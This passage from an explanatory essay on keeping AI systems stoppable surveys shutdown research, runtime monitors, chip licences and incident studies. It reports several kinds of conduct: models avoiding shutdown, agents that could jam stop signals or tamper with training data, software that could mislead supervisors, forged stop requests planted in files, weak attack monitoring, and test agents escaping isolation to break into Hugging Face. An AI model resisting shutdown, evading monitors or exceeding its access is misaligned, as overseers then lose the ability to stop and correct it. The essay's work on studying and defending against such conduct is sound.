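An indifferent system has trouble with the last two. Suppose the radio receiver for a robot's stop signal uses a little battery power, so the robot delivers one fewer parcel a week. The bonus makes the robot's future equally valuable whether or not anyone stops it, so keeping the receiver brings it no benefit. The robot would disconnect the receiver to deliver the extra parcel, even though it has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

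The same thing can happen when the planning software writes its own successor. The stop routine never improves anything by the software's own measure, so the software may leave it out. Soares and colleagues considered this a serious failure because the operator loses control one version later. The robot fleet would have this problem with every script and every new version unless the update gate caught the omission.

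The software would also plan as though nobody would ever stop it. If the probability of a stop is *q*, and being stopped and continuing are both worth 10, its future is worth 10*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10, whatever *q* is. So, like a safely interruptible robot, it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown it knows is coming.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues at best achieved a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. None of the proposals they analysed met all of their requirements.

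### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's theorems suggested that exact indifference is too fragile, since one extra parcel can break a tie. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests instead training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If a robot is going to run for an hour, it prefers delivering 11 parcels to delivering 10. But it has no preference between delivering 10 parcels in one hour and 20 in two, and it picks between them at random. Raising the two-hour total to 21 doesn't create a preference, so the robot still picks at random.

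In the real world, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind chooses between uncertain options as if it couldn't affect when it gets shut down. Suppose the planning software can either get on with its work or first spend time jamming the stop radio.

| | Chance of an early stop | Parcels if stopped early | Parcels if not stopped | Average parcels |
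|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get on with the work | 50% | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Jam the radio first | 10% | 8 | 98 | 89 |

An ordinary planner compares the averages and jams the radio. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length of run is and adds up the results for the two lengths. Working gives 10 + 100 = 110 parcels and jamming gives 8 + 98 = 106, so the agent chooses to work, since jamming would lose two parcels at either length. The rule covers only options that leave the same lengths of run possible, so it wouldn't determine the agent's choice if jamming ruled out an early stop.

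Unlike utility indifference, this proposal has a training method that researchers have tried. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid world. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks in many different grids and to a language model. In one of their grids, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it is due to shut down. If it first presses a button that delays the shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4.

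The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. On the *i*th play, the reward for collecting a coin is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by *m* makes the smaller coin in a short run worth as much as the larger coin in a long one. The number of possible lengths is *k*, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. Because *λ* is below 1, the reward shrinks when the agent has chosen a length more often than its fair share.

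Cullen and colleagues set *λ* to 0.9 and used 32 plays. If the agent presses the button every time, its reward on the last play is multiplied by 0.9^15.5, or about 0.2. If it chooses the short run on that play instead, its reward is multiplied by about 5. An agent with a memory could earn the most by alternating, but an agent without one has to choose at random.

Each agent received two scores. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. In 200 grids not used in training, the two kinds of neural-network agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained in the ordinary way. The language model scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness, but it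 only had to pick one of five written options.

A neutrality of 0.75 is further from an even split than it sounds. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% would get about that score.

The researchers' post *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test closer to the problem, in which language models could accept a loss to influence when they were shut down. The training cut the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

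That is real progress, but 0.30 is still high. If the planning software had one opportunity a day to interfere with its shutdown and took it 30% of the time, it would have a 92% chance of interfering within a week. The company would need a much lower rate before it could rely on this training alone.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the method makes agents worse at their work. In the grid with the two coins, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would collect 51 on average and the ordinary one 100. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score does not show this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. They chose this measure because counting coins alone would reward agents for preferring longer runs.

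How much this would disrupt the warehouse's work depends on what counts as a shutdown. If a flat battery counted, a robot would choose at random whether to charge itself. The company could avoid this by training the robots to treat only a stop command as the end of a run.

A bigger gap appears when the operator wants to correct the system as well as stop it. If an update lowers the robots' reward for speed but leaves them running just as long, the futures with and without the update have the same length, and the agent is allowed to prefer the one without it. It could then resist the correction like any other agent. The operator could avoid this by stopping the system first and changing it while it is off, so that the update comes after the end of the run.

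### An AI whose main goal is to be off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a useful task as its secondary goal. Others had discussed shutdown-seeking AI before him. The main objection is that the AI would switch itself off at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent "fairly safe" but not very useful.

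Conitzer proposes making it difficult, but not too difficult, for an AI to shut itself down. He puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as people can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a simple, fast off button. Any ability that would worry people should be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. An AI too weak to get out does its task, while a dangerously capable one gets out and shuts itself down by pressing the button.

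For example, if people worry that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the internet, they could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits, and tell it the address. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they could offer it the shutdown button as a prize for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating anyone. Because the AI wants to be shut down, it has no reason to hide its abilities, and the shutdown alerts people to them.

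Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

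He accepts that these are strong assumptions. The fourth may be the hardest to believe. A company whose valuable system has just switched itself off will be tempted to make the inner sandbox a bit stronger and start again, and a competitor may do so even if the company doesn't.

The third approach could backfire, because an AI that badly wants to be off might first build other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it arranges the world to suit its plan. Conitzer therefore wants the goal to specify a quick and graceful shutdown, but designers have trouble specifying goals that precisely. Even a successful shutdown could cause harm if people had depended on the AI for years before it solved one of the puzzles and shut down. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. These would be hard to find for a learning system, which may fail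 a puzzle today and solve it next month.

Giving the robots the goal of being stopped would also reward bad behaviour. If supervisors stop any robot that blocks a fire exit, a robot with this goal should block one. Conitzer mentions an alternative in which people promise to shut the AI down once it has done its task reasonably well. The robots would then have a reason to work well, but the company would have to keep switching off its best ones.

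Conitzer offers the method as an addition to other safety measures, which seems the right use for it. It might catch an AI that turned out more capable than its makers expected, but it does not help the operator with the routine work of refusing and reversing updates.

### A stop command that nothing can outweigh

A simpler idea is to penalise disobedience. Suppose the planning software counts ignoring a stop command as a loss of 1,000 parcels. It will obey until ignoring the command would let it deliver 1,001. More generally, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty.

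*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes non-Archimedean utilities, under which a large good can outweigh any amount of a small one, unlike ordinary (Archimedean) utilities, where enough of the small good always wins. The robots' software could score each outcome separately for obeying the stop command and for parcels delivered, using the parcel score only to break ties on obedience. Obeying and delivering nothing would then beat disobeying and delivering a million parcels.

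The paper treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, as in the off-switch game. Each option includes a shutdown instruction alongside the ordinary outcome. One design condition is that preferences about the instruction and preferences about outcomes should be independent. In the warehouse, a big order shouldn't make obedience less important, and a stop command shouldn't change which deliveries are better.

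Giving obedience absolute priority causes trouble when a robot is dealing with probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot has a 99.99% chance of receiving a stop command sent while it works, and a 99.999% chance if it stays next to the router. If nothing can outweigh obeying, this robot and all the others should stay next to the router forever and deliver no parcels.

The designer could avoid this by giving priority only to commands that have already arrived. The robots would then work normally and stop when told. But they would have no special reason to keep their radios working, and software that predicted a stop could jam the signal before it arrived without disobeying a command. A compromise is to require the override to meet a fixed reliability, such as 99.99%, and let the robots work on parcels once it does. This is roughly how engineers specify brakes. Someone would still have to make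 sure that each command is genuine, because a forged stop would also have absolute priority.

### Written rules and trained behaviour

Developers cannot write a utility function directly into a large language model, so they describe how the model should behave and train it to behave that way. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally prioritizes not undermining legitimate human oversight over the model's other values. Claude may object to retraining or shutdown, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging work or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which is when the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring. Under the late-2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

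There is some evidence that models follow such rules if the rules are clear. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction added that shutdown took priority over everything else.

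Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions. But these instructions were in the prompt, which shows that a model can put shutdown first when somebody has just told it to. A company would want the same behaviour even when nobody has given that instruction.

Biyani and colleagues tested each of seven models 9,000 times, interrupting recorded software tasks with a stop request and giving the model a tool to check the request's signature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to comply with 0.3% of requests or fewer in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply with 11.7% in one setting. If each of the 1,000 robots in the fleet independently ignored 0.3% of stop commands, about three would keep moving after each order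 to the whole fleet.

The low rates depended heavily on the signature check. In a smaller test without it, Fable 5's rate in one setting rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also hid forged stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A model that can't verify who sent a request must either resist some genuine requests or obey some forged ones. Even a valid signature didn't always make a model stop immediately. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

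The models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well, as one would expect if their written rules and training worked. But Biyani and colleagues didn't compare versions trained with and without those rules, so the results can't show what caused the good behaviour. They also can't show whether it would survive further training, which can weaken other safety behaviour.

The tests also began only after the shutdown request had arrived, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. That agent would fail a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes this standard as having three requirements: the system must always shut down when asked, shutting down must never be harmful, and the system must make sure that people do ask whenever carrying on would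 do more harm than good. Planning software that hid a rise in near misses from its supervisors would break the last requirement even if it obeyed every stop command.

The tests also did not cover retraining, which matters at least as much for a system whose updates need approval. The company could test this by telling the planning software that the next update will lower its reward for speed, then giving it a routine job that includes access to a copy of the training data. If the software changes the examples that would slow it down, its good record on stop commands is little evidence that it will accept correction.

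## Can the override be placed where the system cannot change it?

The company can give the planning software read-only access to its training data, which makes it much less important whether the software would tamper with the data if it could. The same rule can protect the whole override. The part of the system that learns should not be able to write to the part that permits updates. This works even if nobody knows what goals training has produced, which is a large advantage because those goals can't be observed directly.

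The rule has to cover indirect routes too. If the software can't edit the update gate but can edit a maintenance script that runs every night with full access, it can still change the gate.

### Four things to keep out of reach

The first is credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program use an account. The planning software should never hold a key that signs updates, and a separate service should issue its other credentials and be able to withdraw them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product of this kind from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which has an interest in selling the product, claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

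In the warehouse, the program that carries out the model's outputs should accept only a short list of commands, such as "lift" and "drive to aisle 9", within fixed limits on speed and force. It should run scripts like the tilt script on a computer that can send commands to a robot's arm and nothing else.

The gate still has to read the scripts the software writes in order to check them, and reading them carries some risk. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers because a program tried to read a value that wasn't there. The gate should therefore accept only files in one simple format.

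The operator also needs a safe store of approved versions, because nobody can roll back to a version the software has deleted. The operator can use storage that blocks changes to a file for a set period, and keep another copy offline. This storage is cheap because, if each version takes up 200 gigabytes, a year of monthly versions comes to 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Finally, the software needs computing power, so it shouldn't control the account that pays for its servers or be able to start copies of itself. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. Suspending cloud accounts is rated as currently deployable because cloud companies already do it. But suspension doesn't affect computers that the customer owns, and a customer can move to a provider in another country.

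### A simple controller that can take over

These permissions protect the override, but a supervisor in another city still can't react in time when a robot is half a second from hitting someone. The Simplex architecture, a design from about 1997, addresses this problem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which is unverified and may learn, does the normal work. A simple backup controller keeps the machine safe, though it may do less work. A monitor switches control between the two. Engineers certify the backup and the monitor in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

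On a robot, the three parts might go through these steps ten times a second:

1. The learning controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 2 metres per second".
2. The monitor calculates where the robot would be after following that command for a tenth of a second.
3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.
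5. Once the robot is safe and stable again, the monitor returns control to the learning controller.

The third step makes the monitor act before the robot reaches the boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

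A robot moving at speed *v*, with braking *b* and a time *t* between checks, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a check every tenth of a second, it needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop. The backup therefore has to take over while they are at least 2.85 metres apart.

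This design suits a learning system because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever the main controller changes. Testing alone would be impractical at the standard they cite from commercial aviation, which counts a failure as extremely improbable if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the warehouse company would need about 3 billion robot-hours without a failure. That would take the whole fleet 342 years, and the company would have to start again after every update.

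But some updates affect the backup, as the tilt affected the stop routine. If a robot with a tilted carton can brake only half as hard, it needs 5.35 metres to stop for the same person, and a monitor still set for 2.85 metres would act too late. The mathematical guarantee holds only while the real machine behaves roughly like its model.

The monitor also needs its own computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts share an operating system, a fault in that system can crash the monitor and leave the machine unprotected.

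For some machines, even the backup is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 fighter aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

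A monitor doesn't make a bad controller useful. If the learning controller keeps driving the robot at people, the backup will keep stopping it, and the robot will move few parcels. So Hobbs and colleagues want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller too.

### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

The US Air Force has used a related design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The instructor was in effect a remote override. He saw the problem and sent the right command, but the unconscious pilot couldn't follow it.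 At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment and then flies a fixed manoeuvre. The pilot therefore plays the role of the unverified controller, and the manoeuvre is the backup.

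Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), also a developer, had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, and a count of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly. But the saves are good evidence that a small automatic system can correct a much more capable controller in time.

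Adding such a system later can be difficult. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special computer, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The US government awarded a $138 million contract in 2021 that covered this and other improvements, but reports from Taiwan suggest that some of the older jets won't have the system until 2028. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will also install it on its F-16s soon.

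The warehouse differs from the aircraft in two ways. A pilot can override Auto GCAS, which is reasonable for a trained person, but the robots' learning controller shouldn't be able to override its monitor. The ground is also an unusually easy boundary to define because it stays where the map shows it, whereas people move around in the warehouse aisles.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

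A robot that learns by reinforcement may do dangerous things during training because it hasn't tried them before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield that sits between the learner and its surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

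A computer works out the shield beforehand from a written safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. The shield blocks only those actions that could leave the learner unable to obey the rule.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. At each step, it moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. The rule was to avoid hitting walls, and the shield's only information was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of one. That distance is enough, since a car heading straight for a wall needs about 23 pixels to turn alongside it.

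Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car trained with it never crashed and learned faster than the car trained without it. The unshielded car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end.

Penalising a robot whenever the shield corrects it can make the robot perform worse. In another of the experiments, a robot had to visit two places on a grid without hitting a moving opponent. It found the best route only when it could offer the shield three actions in order of preference and lost no reward for being corrected. With penalties, it settled on a worse route.

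As Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, the main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If a wet floor makes a robot slide further than the model allows, the proof no longer applies.

The warehouse company could also use a shield to protect the override. It has a map of where steel racking blocks the radio, so the shield could stop robots from entering those places. The robots would then stay within range of a stop command whatever they learned, as long as the racking stayed where the map shows it.

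### Licences built into chips

A monitor on each robot does little to control the planning software, which runs on servers. But that software needs chips, and some researchers want to design chips that run only with permission.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licences for advanced data-centre chips. Every such chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip unless it had current firmware and, where required, a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. This would put an expiring permission in hardware, although CNAS mainly wanted to stop people from using smuggled chips.

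A licence could also depend on tests. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist, a co-author of the report, suggested that people might be able to deploy a model only if it scored above a threshold on, say, a safety evaluation. The chip would then enforce an update gate.

Many of the necessary parts exist. Chips already prevent iPhones from installing unauthorised applications, and Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS says that commercial versions generally aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms could develop versions that are in 18 months to four years.

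A single security module gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across each chip. Each block has a counter that works like a prepaid meter:

1. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises its use.
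3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its counter.
5. Each operation subtracts one. At zero, the block stops some small but essential function, such as routing data.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if he is right, blocks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

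The delay is a bigger drawback. Ansari expects development to take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have the controls. If firms had started when he published in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. He takes these figures from the CNAS report, so they aren't an independent estimate.

Petrie warns that a thief who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, while someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. He suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign. He also wants licences to last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. But a system the operator urgently wants to stop could then keep running for days unless somebody cut its power.

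These designs are meant to resist people who can attack a chip with laboratory equipment. The planning software can't physically tamper with the chip it runs on, so the warehouse company could probably manage with a simpler lock, as long as the software couldn't change the firmware. A basic licence lets a chip run any weights, approved or not, and Petrie leaves licences for particular weights to future work.

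### What exists and what it costs

The controls differ a good deal in how soon the company could use them.

| Control | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing credentials | On sale | Legitimate work stops too |
| Suspending a cloud account | In use | Everything on the account stops |
| Monitor with a backup controller | Relatives in use on aircraft | Verifying a backup for each kind of machine, and expensive retrofits |
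| Shield | Tested in simulation | Building a model of what is unsafe |
| Operating licence in a chip | Parts exist, hardened version proposed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Thousands of off-switches in a chip | Design only | About 0.5% of the chip's area, and a new generation of chips |

Ansari puts both hardware off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. He rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many countries would object to foreign control over their chips, as the dispute about Nvidia's chips suggests. Controls on models already in use are further along. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines 20 such controls and finds that 15 have a commercial basis, although their coverage is uneven.

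The company therefore has little reason to wait for the chips. It could protect its credentials, servers and stored versions this year, and add monitors when it next buys robots.

### Boundaries, copies, speed and dependence

A monitor needs a boundary that somebody can write down, such as a minimum distance between a robot and a person. There is no such number for "don't mislead the supervisor". AI companies use other AI models to watch for this kind of behaviour, with mixed results. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in every run. Putting such a monitor where the system cannot change it protects it from tampering but doesn't make it better at recognising attacks.

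The override also controls only the copies that the operator knows about. Ansari notes that developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and no single switch would stop work like that. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that software engineers design systems to survive losing power, so an operator may have to find and stop several backups that its own staff set up.

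Preventing copying is easier than undoing it. If the planning software's weights take up 200 gigabytes and the company limits outgoing internet traffic to 10 kilobytes a second, sending out a full copy would take about 231 days. This works only if the software needs very little outgoing traffic for its normal work.

Speed is a problem wherever a person has to decide. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted in 2026, staff who receive a serious alarm must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Making the pause the default is sensible, but a fleet of robots can do a lot in half an hour, and software can do even more. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would be faster but would bring back the difficulty of specifying in advance what counts as severe.

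People may also come to rely on a system so heavily that nobody dares to stop it. If a hospital gets its medicines through the warehouses, a day's pause could harm patients, so the hospital will have good reason to oppose one. The company could keep enough staff and forklifts to handle urgent orders by hand, and practise doing so. Managers will be tempted to cut this backup because it costs money every month and may never be needed. According to the forum post, emotional attachment to AI systems may create as much pressure against unplugging them as economic dependence does.

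The people who hold the keys can also be persuaded. The planning software may have no write access to the gate, but it writes reports for a supervisor who does. If those reports are the supervisor's only information, the software can influence every decision about its own permissions without touching a protected file. The company should count near misses from the monitors' logs rather than the software's reports, and require a second person who doesn't work with the software to agree before anyone loosens a limit. These measures make persuasion harder but don't rule it out, because somebody has to be able to change the gate and the software may produce an argument that convinces them.

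## Who may use the override, and what happened when systems had to be stopped?

Even an override that the software can't reach does nothing until somebody uses it. In the warehouse that would usually be a supervisor, but it could also be a regulator, a court, the company that supplied the planning model, or a worker in a robot's path. Each needs a way to stop the system and the right to do so. In past accidents, people seem to have often lacked one or the other.

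### What stopped AI systems that did harm?

Perez, a law professor, studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they decided whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements, partly by his own judgement and partly by rules he had registered beforehand.

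He dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in time | 32 |

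The 80% depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and some bruises, and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already over. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. An operator who wants to prevent the next accident would probably count both.

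Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents that nobody stopped. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either authority or technology was lacking. In 506 of those, the means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make anyone use it. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend, despite well-documented complaints about its accuracy and racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. Only 126 incidents lacked the technology, so a better switch alone would have supplied what was missing in about one in eight of the 972.

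In agentic systems like the warehouse robots, which pursue an objective over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was instead technical in 30 of 35 cases. In the mall accident and a fatal Tesla crash the same year, the machine could not reliably detect the hazard in time. A remote stop button would not have helped much, because nobody at a distance would have noticed soon enough to press it. These accidents support putting a monitor on each robot more than they support a remote override.

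Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. This is mildly reassuring, but half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few people used capable agents.

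The method has weak points. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the answer in five. His instructions also treated harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases, so the finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on classifying such harm this way.

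The database also contains only reported incidents. A supervisor who stops a robot before it hits anyone seldom makes the news. The 80% therefore describes how reported harms ended, and overrides in general could fail much less often.

### A chatbot that learned from strangers

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Tay began producing racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

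Microsoft had the means and the authority to stop Tay, and it did so fairly quickly. But there was no check on what users taught the chatbot before it affected its replies, so the company could only react. Rolling Tay back to its first version would not have helped for long, because the same users could have taught it the same things again. An update gate would have given Microsoft a chance to reject what those users taught it. However, learning from conversation was much of Tay's appeal, and the gate would have slowed that learning.

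Tay's faults were easy to recognise, but OpenAI had a harder decision nine years later with the flattering version of GPT-4o, because many users liked it.

### An order that stopped more than it asked for

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

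On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. It objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company trained a new filter that blocked the method the researchers had found, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

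The government had asked for narrower permissions but got a complete stop, because the system couldn't tell the two groups of users apart. If an override has several settings, the system needs the information to apply each one. The warehouse company could have the same problem. If a safety inspector ordered its robots to keep away from visitors, and the robots couldn't tell visitors from staff, the company would have to stop them all.

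The legal basis was also odd, because export controls mainly keep sensitive goods and knowledge out of foreign hands, and here they shut off access for Americans too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by Alan Rozenshtein in *Lawfare*, an online publication about law and national security. He thinks the episode exposed an enormous government power over advanced AI, with no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Perez adds that the government never published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process.

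### A break-in that the victim stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and got onto the internet. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

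OpenAI owned the agents and could have shut them down at any point, but, like Wiener's factory owner, it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face knew that something was wrong but could only defend its own computers, not stop the agents.

The agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to be able to read but not change. A common memory gives a fleet of robots a similar channel. The robots have to write to that memory, so the company should at least be able to cut off the memory separately from the robots. According to Perez, no law he surveyed covers this kind of stop.

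OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for alarms after this incident. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and raises the alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it said this. The rule is probably the more valuable change, because staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they pause it.

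### What the law requires

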